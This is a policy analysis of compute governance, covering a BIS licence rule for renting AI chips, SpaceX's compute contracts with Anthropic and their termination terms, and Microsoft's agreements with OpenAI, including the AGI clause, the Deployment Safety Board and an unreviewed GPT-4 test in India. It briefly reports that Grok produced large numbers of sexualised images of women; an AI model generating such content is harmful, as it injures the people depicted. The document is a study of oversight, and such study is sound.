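The main argument for the rule is that a company can train the same model on rented chips as on chips it owns, so a restriction on buying is much weaker if renting remains unrestricted. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes cloud access as "a path of least resistance" for companies that want to avoid controls on physical chips. BIS calls the new licence requirement a "logical extension" of those controls. The agency's stated concerns include the use of advanced AI to develop weapons, conduct cyber-espionage and spread disinformation.

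The rule also depends mostly on facts that a data centre operator can check, since it can count chips and ask for ownership documents without inspecting the customer's code. This should make compliance easier than under the 2024 draft, which would have required providers to consider whether a model could assist in a cyberattack. Shell companies could still hide their owners, and a Chinese founder could move a company's headquarters abroad. BIS expects suppliers to look into who controls a company as well as who formally owns it, but a company that has actually moved may no longer need a licence.

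Other objections are commercial. American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* warns that the Remote Access Security Act and a separate bill to control exports of AI systems would probably limit US innovation as well as restrict US adversaries. Foreign data centres may also lose valuable Chinese customers or switch to Chinese chips, as Tan warned of earlier proposals. A switch is especially likely if China can export more chips.

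BIS also introduced these changes without first holding the usual public comment period. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that BIS relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to skip this step. Acting quickly gave companies less time to move chips or sign contracts before the restrictions began. But operators could not seek corrections to the threshold or the definition of linked data centres before these became binding, and operators must apply for licences while BIS is still collecting comments.

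The case for the rule is weaker if its purpose is to make AI development safer in general. The licence requirement depends on a company's nationality, determined by the location of its headquarters, and not on its safety precautions. A supplier would need a licence to rent 800 new H100s in Japan to a Chinese hospital-software company, even for training a harmless model that reads medical scans. § 744.24 would not require a licence or a safety test if an American developer rented 100,000 of the same chips there to train a model with dangerous abilities.

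BIS could attach safety conditions to individual licences, much as it attached customer checks to H200 sales in January. A condition might require a Chinese customer to allow testing of a model before using it. Such conditions would apply only to companies that needed a licence because of where they were based. To impose the same condition on OpenAI's training in Abilene, the government would need a law covering domestic developers or the cloud companies that serve them.

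## SpaceX's contracts with Anthropic

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, became a large compute provider in February 2026 when it acquired xAI, the developer of the Grok models. Three months later it agreed to rent an entire data centre to Anthropic, one of xAI's competitors. Musk said that SpaceX could take the machines back if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. No published contract contains that condition, but from early 2027 either company will be able to end the agreements on 90 days' notice without giving a reason.

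### The announcement and Musk's statement

On 6 May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would use all the computing capacity of Colossus 1, SpaceX's first data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, which amounted to more than 300 megawatts of power and over 220,000 Nvidia chips. Anthropic was short of compute. According to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026), Amodei told developers the same day that revenue and usage had been growing at a rate of 80-fold a year, when the company had planned for tenfold. The announcement did not include the deal's price, length or termination terms.

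Musk explained the decision in posts on X, which Willison, a software developer, collected on a weblog. He said he had spent time with senior Anthropic staff to learn how they made sure their Claude models were good for humanity, and was impressed. He was also willing to lease Colossus 1 because xAI had already moved its training to a newer site, Colossus 2. He warned that SpaceX could take the machines back if Anthropic's AI took "actions that harm humanity".

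Fortune (2026) called this a "kill-switch clause" but noted that it came from a reply on X and did not appear in the press release. Euronews (2026) reported that nobody had confirmed whether the contract included it.

### The terms SpaceX disclosed

SpaceX was about to sell shares to the public, so it had to describe its business in a registration statement (Form S-1) filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In the 20 May version, which Willison (2026) quotes, SpaceX disclosed that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June. Either company could end the agreements on 90 days' notice. The deal now also covered part of Colossus 2.

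Musk soon played down the deal's length, writing that SpaceX "has not committed to leasing Colossus for years" and describing a "180-day lease with 90-day notice mutual cancellation thereafter", according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*. He gave commercial reasons, saying SpaceX had asked for the short term because it might need the compute back. Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Warns SpaceX Could Pull Back Anthropic's $45B AI Compute Deal* reported that SpaceX could reclaim the compute if capacity became "super tight".

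In an amended filing on 1 June, SpaceX said that neither side could give notice during the first three months. Those three months plus the 90-day notice period come to about 180 days, so Musk's description fits the filing if his 180 days included the notice period. If the notice period came after the 180 days, the minimum term would be about 270 days, which contradicts the filing.

The fullest public description is in SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days later. It puts the capacity at about 325,000 Nvidia chips and confirms that Anthropic keeps ownership of its models and data. It also states that SpaceX can move the capacity to its own projects if it needs to. The description includes no condition about harm or safety.

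### Why the contracts are not public

CoreWeave filed its agreement with OpenAI, but SpaceX did not file its agreements with Anthropic. The SEC's staff asked about this on 29 May, and SpaceX's lawyers replied on 1 June. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter article comparing the two companies' filings, quotes the reply.

SEC rules do not usually require a company to file contracts made in the ordinary course of business. One exception is a contract on which the business is "substantially dependent". SpaceX gave two reasons why the exception did not apply. If Anthropic left, the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers", or SpaceX could use it for its own models. Each side could also leave on 90 days' notice, which SpaceX considered inconsistent with substantial dependence. The short notice period therefore helped SpaceX keep the full contracts private.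 Usvyatsky and McKenna (2026) report in *Post-mortem* that the SEC published the letters on 13 July, a month after the share sale.

The harm condition is therefore known only from Musk's post. The unfiled contracts could still contain it, but a right to withdraw 325,000 chips without the usual notice would be important to anyone buying shares in either company, so one might expect the companies' summaries to mention it. Musk may have been describing the notice right in moral terms, since a company that can end a contract for any reason can end it because it thinks the customer's AI is harmful.

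### The larger agreements of October

Anthropic kept renting more compute, and by the end of September its contracts with SpaceX were worth up to $84.5 billion, according to a Reuters report summarised in 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026). The maximum had risen to $120.5 billion by the time Anthropic filed its own S-1 on 26 October. The table compares the terms, using Cape Fear Advisors' quotations from the October filing.

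| | SpaceX's filings, June 2026 | Anthropic's filing, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly payment at full capacity | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion, expected from December |
| Total if the contracts run to the end | About $44 billion to $46 billion | Up to $120.5 billion |
| First date for giving notice | About August 2026 | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for the other |
| Earliest exit | Early November 2026 | About 1 April 2027 and 30 May 2027 |

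Both companies have the same exit dates. The dates in the last row assume that the non-cancellable periods end on the first day of January and March, because Anthropic gives only the months. If they end on the last day, the earliest exits would be 1 May and 29 June. The quoted wording might also allow a company to give notice during the initial period and leave as soon as it ends, making the earliest exits January and March, but confirming this would require seeing the contracts.

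The amendments made the arrangement more stable for a few months. Under the June terms, SpaceX could have taken back the machines, or Anthropic could have stopped paying for them, by early November. Under the October terms, neither company can use the notice right to leave before 2027.

### What a cut-off would stop

Anthropic rented Colossus 1 mainly to serve customers. Tom Brown, its head of compute, wrote in May that Anthropic would use the capacity for inference, according to *Anthropic Is Paying SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month for AI Compute* (2026). The company raised customers' usage limits the day it announced the deal.

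Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had trouble with delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centres. Tom's Hardware explains that mixed chip generations matter less to Anthropic because inference, unlike training, does not need the chips to be closely synchronised.

If SpaceX withdrew the capacity, Anthropic would have to serve fewer users or restore the old limits. It could keep every model available, because Claude also runs on other suppliers' machines. Anthropic would choose which work to drop, and a customer using Claude for something dangerous might notice no change. Closing Colossus 1 would therefore be a poor way to stop a harmful model already in use.

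The effect on training would be mostly indirect. To keep serving paying customers, Anthropic might move chips from research to inference, which would slow its next model. The cut-off could also disrupt some training directly, because generating answers is a large part of reinforcement learning and SpaceX's description of the agreements includes no limits on the kind of work Anthropic can run. Colossus 2, where SpaceX was training Grok 5 in June, is suitable for large training runs. Brown's statement is also from May, before Anthropic began renting much of its current capacity.

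Even if Anthropic were training on all of it, 90 days would be long enough to finish a very large run. Suppose that each of the 325,000 chips is as fast as an H100 and achieves 40 per cent of its peak speed with 16-bit numbers. In 90 days they would perform

325,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁷ operations.

This is a hundred times the EU threshold of 10²⁵, and the same chips would reach SB 1047's threshold of 10²⁶ in about nine days. The chips are of several types and are spread over two sites, so Anthropic would be unlikely to use them all for one model, but a tenth of them would still reach 10²⁶ by the end of the notice period. A developer that received notice at the start of such a run could finish it and copy the model elsewhere before the machines shut down, so the notice would affect the next run instead.

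### Finding replacement capacity

Anthropic would have much more trouble replacing the machines within 90 days. SpaceX says it brought the first cluster of Colossus 1, which is in an existing factory, into service in 122 days, and the first cluster of Colossus 2 in 91. It puts the industry benchmark for a 100-megawatt data centre on a new site at about two years, and Colossus 1 has three times that power. Even a builder that matched SpaceX's best time would need 91 days, and would then have only a first cluster ready.

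Anthropic would instead rely on capacity it has already ordered elsewhere. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, estimates that the company's longer-term commitments to other suppliers come to about $45.8 billion in the year to September 2027. SpaceX's full rate is $37 billion a year. Anthropic says its short-term compute costs significantly more than comparable long-term capacity, so these figures overstate SpaceX's share of the computing, but the gap would still be very large.

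Much of Anthropic's remaining supply is uncertain. About $213.8 billion of its commitments can still be terminated or depend on conditions such as a supplier's ability to raise money, and Anthropic expects to pay only $4.3 billion of that by the end of September 2027. SpaceX could leave both agreements months before most of this capacity arrives. An exit in 2028 or 2029 would probably hurt Anthropic less.

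### A right to leave compared with a safety condition

The right to terminate on notice is a form of termination for convenience, which AWS reserves in its standard terms but CoreWeave lacks in its published agreement with OpenAI. With such a right, SpaceX has almost no need for a harm condition. The table compares the notice right and the harm condition with a safety condition that has defined terms.

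| | 90 days' notice | Condition in Musk's post | Defined safety condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | None | "Actions that harm humanity" | A stated event, such as a missed safety test |
| Evidence | None | Unspecified | Documents or results that the contract names |
| Appeal | Only over whether the notice was valid | Unspecified | Time to correct the failure, then an independent decision |
| Accountability | SpaceX need not give a reason | Presumably Musk decides | Written reasons that an outsider can check |
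| Speed | 90 days, starting in 2027 at the earliest | Possibly immediate | As the contract provides |

Musk's condition would add to the right to leave on notice. It could apply during the initial periods, when neither company can use that right, and it might let SpaceX act immediately in an emergency. Without the condition, SpaceX could still switch the machines off, but it would be breaking the contract unless another clause allowed this.

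The condition would be hard to enforce even if it were in the contract. If a criminal used Claude to plan a cyberattack, Anthropic could argue that the criminal caused the harm, that its safeguards stopped many other attacks, or that one crime is not a harm to humanity. A court would have no obvious standard for deciding. Willison assumes that Musk would set the criteria himself and describes the statement as a new supply risk for Anthropic.

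Commercial contracts can contain much clearer triggers, such as the number of chips delivered, which both sides can count. Google rented compute from SpaceX in June under a contract that set a number of chips to be delivered by 30 September. If SpaceX missed that deadline, Google could leave after a one-month grace period. *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, reports that Google could instead keep the chips that had arrived and pay proportionately less.

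A safety clause could follow the same pattern. It might require Anthropic to give SpaceX a certificate from a named outside evaluator before training a model with more than a set number of operations. If the certificate was missing and Anthropic did not supply it within two weeks, SpaceX could suspend the training job. An arbitrator with technical knowledge would hear any dispute within days. SpaceX would not need to see the model or judge its abilities, which a provider cannot do from its own records.

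Such a clause would work only as well as the evaluator's tests. A dangerous model might pass, and a developer might keep its declared training just below the limit. The arbitrator's decision would also have little effect if SpaceX kept its right to leave on notice, because it could lose the case and immediately give 90 days' notice. For the appeal to be useful, the parties would have to limit that right, for example by barring SpaceX from using it during a safety dispute and for some months afterwards.

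A reasonable argument for leaving a provider its discretion is that safety tests are immature, and evidence of danger may be suggestive long before it would satisfy an arbitrator. A provider that can end a contract without giving reasons can act on a suspicion without having to defend its judgement in public or reveal a confidential warning. This is an advantage if the provider is careful and cares about safety.

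SpaceX is a poor test of that argument because it competes with Anthropic, its customer. Ending the contracts would free chips for Grok and weaken a rival, so an outsider could not tell whether SpaceX had acted for safety or business reasons. SpaceX's record on AI harm is also weak. Euronews reports that Grok produced at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women over nine days in early 2026, which led to investigations on three continents. Few people inside the company could overrule Musk, who was due to hold about 82 per cent of the votes after the share sale.

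A right to terminate on notice may also be useful to a government that has no legal power over a developer. Officials could ask SpaceX to end the contracts, and SpaceX could do so without breaking them. SpaceX has reason to listen because it earns money as the US government's main launch provider. Anthropic would have no order to challenge in court and might never learn of the request. If the contracts allowed termination only under a defined condition, SpaceX would at least have to point to a failure by Anthropic.

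### How far each company depends on the other

SpaceX assured the SEC that it could easily find other customers. This was probably true for the chips, since frontier developers were short of compute and Google signed its own contract four days after the letter. It is more doubtful that SpaceX could easily do without Anthropic's money. At the full June rate, Anthropic would pay $3.75 billion a quarter, compared with SpaceX's total revenue of $4.69 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

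In its third-quarter report, SpaceX disclosed that an unnamed "Customer B" had supplied 34.5 per cent of its revenue, or about $5.0 billion, up from 19.5 per cent in the second quarter. Customer B is Anthropic, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic had overtaken the US government as SpaceX's largest customer, and SpaceX's AI business made its first profit in the same quarter.

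Anthropic's share of SpaceX's revenue will probably rise. At $3.1 billion a month, Anthropic would pay $9.3 billion a quarter, which would be more than 40 per cent of the total if SpaceX also receives Google's full fee and its other revenue stays the same. If Anthropic left, few other companies could quickly take over so much capacity, so SpaceX might have to divide it among several customers or leave some of it idle for months. It could use the chips for Grok, but would then have to make up the lost revenue from its own users.

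Anthropic's dependence shows more clearly in its costs. It bought $5.0 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter, about half of its spending on compute and infrastructure. It attributed most of an operating loss of $567 million to this purchase and an accounting charge for donations. Anthropic does not name the supplier, but the $5.0 billion is close to what SpaceX received from Customer B.

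Anthropic plans to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity as it becomes available. Cape Fear Advisors therefore expects SpaceX to be the first large supplier that Anthropic drops. SpaceX has the most power over Anthropic in the first half of 2027, when it can give notice and most of the replacement capacity is unfinished. After that, Anthropic may be more likely than SpaceX to leave.

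SpaceX's advantage could last longer if other suppliers struggle to borrow. Musk wrote in October that lenders had almost completely stopped lending to companies that earned money only from AI data centres. These companies are his competitors, so he has an interest in saying this. If he is right, some of Anthropic's planned capacity will arrive late or never, and Anthropic will need SpaceX for longer.

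Mutual dependence makes a provider's threat to withdraw compute less believable as a means of oversight. SpaceX would lose about $3.1 billion for each month that all of Anthropic's capacity stood idle. A provider might accept that loss to respond to an obvious catastrophe, but probably not to respond to an ambiguous test result.

### Google's contract and the use of notice to raise prices

Google agreed on 5 June to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029 for about 110,000 Nvidia chips, or about $30 billion over the full term. According to GKToday's *SpaceX Signs Computing-Power Agreement With Google*, either company may end the contract on 90 days' notice after 31 December 2026. The contract could therefore end as early as around the start of April 2027, close to the first date in Anthropic's agreements.

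SpaceX could use these rights to charge more. In January it might give Anthropic notice on the first agreement and offer a new one at a higher price. Anthropic would have 90 days to accept the new price or find other machines. A 10 per cent price increase across both agreements would bring SpaceX another $310 million a month.

Google's contract suggests room for a price increase. Its price is about $8,400 per chip each month, while the terms Anthropic agreed to in May come to about $3,800. Newer chips may explain some or all of the difference, since Colossus 1 contains older ones. Anthropic has not disclosed how many chips it will get for $3.1 billion a month, so its current price per chip is unknown.

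Demand also seemed to favour SpaceX by late November, when Musk said that Google wanted more compute from the company (Kowalski, 2026, *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute*), though a seller has an obvious reason to say this before a negotiation. Google and Anthropic can both leave on the same notice as SpaceX, which limits how much SpaceX can demand. If demanding 10 per cent more drove Anthropic away and left the machines idle for one month, SpaceX would lose as much as the increase would have earned in ten months.

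A price rise could slow Anthropic's work, but it would do so whether or not the work was dangerous, and a developer with enough money could pay it. SpaceX could also ask for safety terms in the same negotiation, such as an outside test before each large training run. Anthropic might well accept a test more readily than paying another $310 million a month. The terms the two companies have published so far cover money, capacity and dates.

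## Microsoft's contracts with OpenAI

Microsoft has supplied OpenAI with computing power since 2019, under agreements that have covered much more than money, capacity and dates. Under one clause, Microsoft would have lost its rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI built artificial general intelligence (AGI). Another term limited the size of the models Microsoft could train itself, and a joint safety board reviewed new models before release. These arrangements served some of the same purposes as regulation, but only the two companies could enforce them. They rewrote their agreements in October 2025 and again in April 2026, when they removed the AGI clause.

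### From exclusive supplier to main supplier

In 2019 Microsoft invested in OpenAI and became its exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI needed expensive computing power and gave Microsoft extensive rights over its work in return, according to Fortune (2025). For the next five years OpenAI relied mainly on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.

Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's new computing capacity in January 2025, when OpenAI announced Stargate, which Windows Central describes as a $500 billion project to build data centres across the United States. Microsoft kept a right of first refusal, so OpenAI had to offer it the chance to supply any new capacity before turning to another company.

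That right lasted nine months, until an agreement that OpenAI (2025) announced on 28 October 2025. OpenAI promised to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services, but it could now buy compute from any provider. Except for US national security customers, Azure remained the only cloud that could offer OpenAI's API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its models.

The partnership came under strain again when OpenAI made a large deal with Amazon. Directions on Microsoft (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to buy two gigawatts of capacity on Amazon's own AI chips, and that Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the deal but took no legal action, and the companies amended their contract instead. Under the amendment, which Microsoft (2026) announced on 27 April 2026, OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud. Microsoft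 is still its "primary cloud partner", and new products appear on Azure first unless Microsoft cannot support them and chooses not to. The announcement does not mention the $250 billion purchase, which presumably still stands.

A government could most easily have overseen OpenAI through its cloud provider before 2025, when Microsoft was the main supplier. Microsoft's billing records covered most of OpenAI's compute, and OpenAI had no other supplier of similar size to fall back on. But no law gave Microsoft an oversight role in those years, and by 2026, when Congress and the states were debating stronger controls on frontier training, OpenAI had spread its work over several suppliers.

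Microsoft still earns a lot from OpenAI. Bishop (2026) reports in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in revenue in the quarter ending 30 September 2026, about 11 per cent of Microsoft's total. Even if all of this were spending on Azure, OpenAI would need more than six years to spend $250 billion at that rate. Microsoft could bear losing OpenAI more easily than SpaceX could bear losing Anthropic, which supplies about a third of SpaceX's revenue.

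OpenAI warned investors in a 2026 document that its business could suffer if Microsoft changed or ended the partnership, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Flags Microsoft as a 'Risk Factor' Ahead of Potential IPO*. An OpenAI spokesperson called the document a standard legal-risk disclosure. The terms announced in October and April include no right similar to SpaceX's right to leave on 90 days' notice, and no right for Microsoft to stop a training run on safety grounds.

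### The AGI clause

OpenAI began as a non-profit with a mission to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. A commercial partner with full rights to its technology could have made that harder, so in 2019 OpenAI announced that it would license only some of its "pre-AGI technologies". Willison (2026) explains in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would become void if OpenAI achieved AGI. The companies several times changed how they would test for AGI, who would decide whether it had been achieved, and what would happen if it had.

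| Agreement | Test for AGI | Who decides | What Microsoft would lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | A system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | OpenAI's board | Its commercial rights to the technology |
| 2023 | Systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit | OpenAI, using a method that Microsoft approves | Its commercial rights to the technology |
| October 2025 | Not announced | OpenAI, then an independent expert panel | Exclusivity, its share of OpenAI's revenue and some research rights |
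| April 2026 | None for the main licence or revenue share | Nobody | Nothing, since fixed dates apply |

The 2019 definition of AGI came from OpenAI's charter and was a poor basis for a commercial contract. Two experts could disagree about whether a system outperformed people at "most" valuable work, especially if it wrote excellent software but could not repair a boiler. OpenAI would have gained from declaring AGI early, while Microsoft would have gained from denying it for as long as possible. *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) reports that outsiders could not read the 36-page contract until 2026, when it became an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company.

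The 2023 test replaced this question with a financial one. The Information, as quoted by Willison, reported that OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled. The Decoder reports that the systems did not need to have earned the money yet, but Microsoft had to approve the method for deciding whether they could. Microsoft therefore had a say in deciding whether OpenAI had reached AGI, which would have caused Microsoft to lose its rights.

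The sum was close to what OpenAI had agreed to pay Microsoft. A Microsoft memo from January 2023 put the company's target return at $92 billion on an investment of $13 billion, according to California Insider. The target was due to rise with inflation and by another 20 per cent a year from 2025 until OpenAI met it. The AGI test was roughly a test of whether OpenAI's systems could earn enough to pay its investors in full. It made sense to end an investor's rights at that point, but the test was a bad measure of danger, because a model that helped someone make a biological weapon might earn very little.

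In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent expert panel would make the final decision on any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. They did not announce who would choose the experts, what evidence the experts would see or how long they could take. The companies also made the consequences for Microsoft much milder. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models developed after AGI, subject to "appropriate safety guardrails" that the companies did not describe. After verification, it would lose its exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue. Its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first.

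On 27 February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement that the definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether it had been achieved were unchanged. On 27 April, they announced that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft's licence would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. Willison, Directions on Microsoft and The Decoder all conclude that the AGI clause is gone. The announcement does not cover Microsoft's access to research methods, so the expert panel could still have some role there.

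Microsoft and OpenAI had bargained over the clause while negotiating OpenAI's restructuring. The Decoder reported that Microsoft wanted to remove it and extend its rights beyond 2030, while OpenAI wanted Microsoft to approve the restructuring and accept less than the 20 per cent of revenue OpenAI was paying. They also discussed replacing AGI with "artificial superintelligence", a threshold that would have taken longer to reach.

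The clause determined who could sell the technology. Even in its strongest form, it would not have stopped OpenAI from training or releasing a dangerous model. It might have improved safety if OpenAI's board was more careful than Microsoft, because the board could have kept its most powerful system away from a company under pressure to use it in products. If the board was no more careful, the clause would only have changed who profited.

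### The limit on Microsoft's own models

The agreements also barred Microsoft, the compute supplier, from pursuing AGI itself and capped the size of the models it could train, according to *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for 'superintelligence'* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025). The Decoder cites a Wall Street Journal report that the ban on building AGI was due to last until 2030. Mustafa Suleyman, who joined Microsoft in 2024 to run its consumer AI unit, called the cap "a big limitation" for a company of Microsoft's scale.

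The contract set a ceiling on the computing Microsoft could use to train a model, whereas the EU's threshold only adds duties. Neither company has published the figure. Goldman and Kahn report that the contract measured it in FLOPS, or operations per second, as a rough approximation of the total computing used in training. If the contract limited only speed, Microsoft could have trained a larger model by taking more time.

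OpenAI had a reason to enforce the limit, but Microsoft held the records. OpenAI could not inspect Microsoft's data centres the way a cloud provider can monitor a customer's machines, so it would have had to rely on Microsoft's figures, leaks or, if it had negotiated one, an audit right. Suleyman's complaint suggests that Microsoft complied, perhaps because a breach would have endangered its access to OpenAI's models.

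The October 2025 agreement let Microsoft pursue AGI alone or with other companies. A compute threshold would apply only if Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before OpenAI had declared AGI. OpenAI described the thresholds as "significantly larger" than the systems then used to train leading models, so Microsoft could train much larger models before reaching them. The new condition on using OpenAI's technology was also harder to check than a simple cap on compute, because Microsoft's usage records could show how large a training run was but not whether its researchers had used one of OpenAI's methods.

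The timing of this limit suggests a commercial purpose. It applied before the declaration of AGI, and the companies announced no limit for the more powerful systems that might follow. A safety regulator would probably tighten the rules as models became more capable. OpenAI had an obvious business reason to keep its largest investor from using OpenAI's research to overtake it.

The April 2026 announcement does not mention compute thresholds. In June, *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) reported that Microsoft was building its own frontier models and that the rewritten contract left it free to compete directly with OpenAI. If Microsoft builds these models without OpenAI's technology, the October thresholds would not apply to them, even if the contract still includes those thresholds.

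### The Deployment Safety Board

The joint Deployment Safety Board came closer to a safety regulator than anything else in the partnership. In a statement to the British government, Microsoft (2023) explained that the two companies had set up its procedures in 2021, before any law or outside commitment required them to. The process had four steps:

1. The companies agreed on levels of capability that would trigger a review.
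2. When a model reached one, their teams prepared documents on its risks, including the results of adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave) and, where appropriate, outside evaluations.
3. The board reviewed the model before its first release or its use in another product.
4. Microsoft then carried out a separate review of any product of its own that used the model.

The board reviewed several frontier models in this way, including GPT-4. It had much better evidence than a cloud provider could get from billing or power records, because its members came from the companies that built and used the model and could examine its behavior and safeguards. However, the board reviewed models just before deployment, so a developer could already have finished a dangerous model by the time anyone discussed it, and a thief could steal that model even if it was never released.

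In its statement, Microsoft did not explain how the board voted, what happened if the two companies disagreed or what the penalty was if either skipped a review. Passing a review was also limited proof that a model was safe. In testimony for the Musk trial, Helen Toner, one of the OpenAI directors who dismissed Altman in 2023, described building AI models as closer to alchemy than chemistry. She said the safety board's methods had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to trial coverage by Lopatto (2026).

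The board does not appear in the October 2025 or April 2026 announcements. The companies may have kept it, replaced it or let it lapse. OpenAI can now sell its models through other clouds, so a board that included only Microsoft and OpenAI would be less suited to deciding on every release.

### The test of GPT-4 in India

In 2022 Microsoft tested the unreleased GPT-4 on Bing users in India without their knowledge. Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises an investigation by The New Yorker, which found that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft went ahead without the joint board's clearance.

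The public learned about this slowly. In February 2023, after Bing's new chatbot had disturbing conversations with journalists, Microsoft told Semafor that it had been testing a chat feature in India since late 2020, based on "earlier models". Madhyamam Online reports that Microsoft first denied the account of the GPT-4 test and later admitted it. Microsoft's early statements would have given outsiders no reason to think that anyone had bypassed the safety board.

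The test apparently caused no serious harm. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee who testified at the Musk trial, did not consider the model a huge risk. She worried about the precedent, because companies that skip a review when little is at stake may do the same with a more dangerous system, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. It is also harder to defend a release on the grounds that the model was harmless when reviewers have not finished checking it.

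Microsoft was acting mainly in its own commercial interest. It was preparing a new version of Bing to compete with Google and could learn from real users before the launch. Microsoft had the model and the machines to run it, so it was physically able to proceed despite OpenAI's objection. OpenAI could have complained, sued or withheld later models, but each would have damaged its relationship with the company that supplied its compute and much of its money.

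Microsoft announced a larger investment in OpenAI in January 2023 and launched the new Bing in February. Before the launch, OpenAI warned Microsoft about "inaccurate or bizarre" answers from an early model, according to a Wall Street Journal report described in Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat's unhinged responses*. Microsoft later told the British government that it had tested the model extensively with OpenAI before the launch and had begun with a limited preview. In both cases the more cautious advice reportedly came from the developer, whereas proposals for oversight through cloud providers usually expect the provider to restrain the developer.

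### November 2023

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being consistently candid with the directors. The non-profit board could do this without asking Microsoft, even though it had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI. This arrangement was supposed to let the directors put OpenAI's mission ahead of its investors' interests.

Within 24 hours, Microsoft had finished the legal work for a subsidiary that could hire Altman, the OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and possibly many of their staff, according to The American Bazaar's report on testimony by Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. In *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman*, Atkins (2026) reports that Nadella acknowledged Microsoft had offered to pay up to $29 billion to bring them over. That was more than twice Microsoft's $13 billion investment in OpenAI.

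The offer weakened the directors' position because nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. The directors could still legally choose a chief executive, but that person would have little to run if the staff left. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him left. Bret Taylor, who chairs the OpenAI foundation, testified that the outgoing board technically appointed its successors, according to California Insider.

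Microsoft's control of compute made its offer to hire OpenAI's staff much more credible. It owned the data centres where OpenAI trained its models and had a licence to OpenAI's technology, so the staff could have resumed much of their work at Microsoft. Few other employers could have promised this. Because Microsoft could give the people who made OpenAI valuable a way to continue their work outside OpenAI, it did not need to cut off OpenAI's compute or threaten to.

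Nadella denied demanding Altman's reinstatement. According to Courthouse News, he testified that he could not get clear answers from the directors about their decision, worried about a mass departure of staff, and wanted to reassure Microsoft's customers that their services would continue. He also wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from founding a rival company or joining Google or xAI. These are ordinary reasons for a company to protect a large investment, and many businesses relied on OpenAI's models through Azure. But Nadella was defending Microsoft's access to talent and technology, and he had no duty to ask whether the directors' concerns about Altman were justified.

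Even if the board handled the dismissal badly, the episode points to a problem for oversight. Any safety institution inside a developer, including a board that can dismiss the chief executive, is weaker if a supplier can hire the developer's staff and give them the same machines. A future board that stopped a training run because of a frightening test result could face a similar offer. A supplier that cared about safety might decline to make one, but Microsoft had no contractual or legal duty to do so in 2023.

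### Terms that both companies can rewrite

The limit on Microsoft's own models shows that a private rule can work for years. OpenAI benefited from it, and Microsoft risked losing a valuable licence by breaking it. The Deployment Safety Board's reviews were harder to enforce. The people they protected, such as Bing's users in India, were not parties to the contract and did not know that a review had not taken place. OpenAI objected to the missing review but depended too heavily on Microsoft to impose a serious penalty.

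A private agreement can also begin sooner than a law and draw on better information. Microsoft and OpenAI were reviewing models together in 2021, two years before President Biden's executive order on AI and three before SB 1047. Their teams recorded the risks they found and the tests they ran, and these records could help a later regulator or court. Microsoft did not consider private review sufficient by itself, and in the same 2023 statement it supported internationally coordinated licensing for the most capable models, with regular exchanges of information between developers and regulators.

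The AGI clause shows that a contract term offers little protection once both parties prefer something else. In April 2026 Microsoft obtained a licence and payments that a declaration of AGI could not end early, and it stopped paying OpenAI a share of Microsoft's revenue. OpenAI obtained a cap on what it owed and the freedom to sell through Microsoft's competitors. Anyone who had counted on the clause to keep AGI out of a commercial company's hands had no vote on the change and could not have sued to keep the clause.

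Public officials had more influence over OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring because it needed approval from the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Fortune reports that California's attorney general said his office had secured concessions on the use of charitable assets and on prioritizing safety. OpenAI's chair, Taylor, confirmed that the company had made several changes after talks with both offices. The attorneys general can take a company to court, and they do not sell compute to OpenAI or own its shares.

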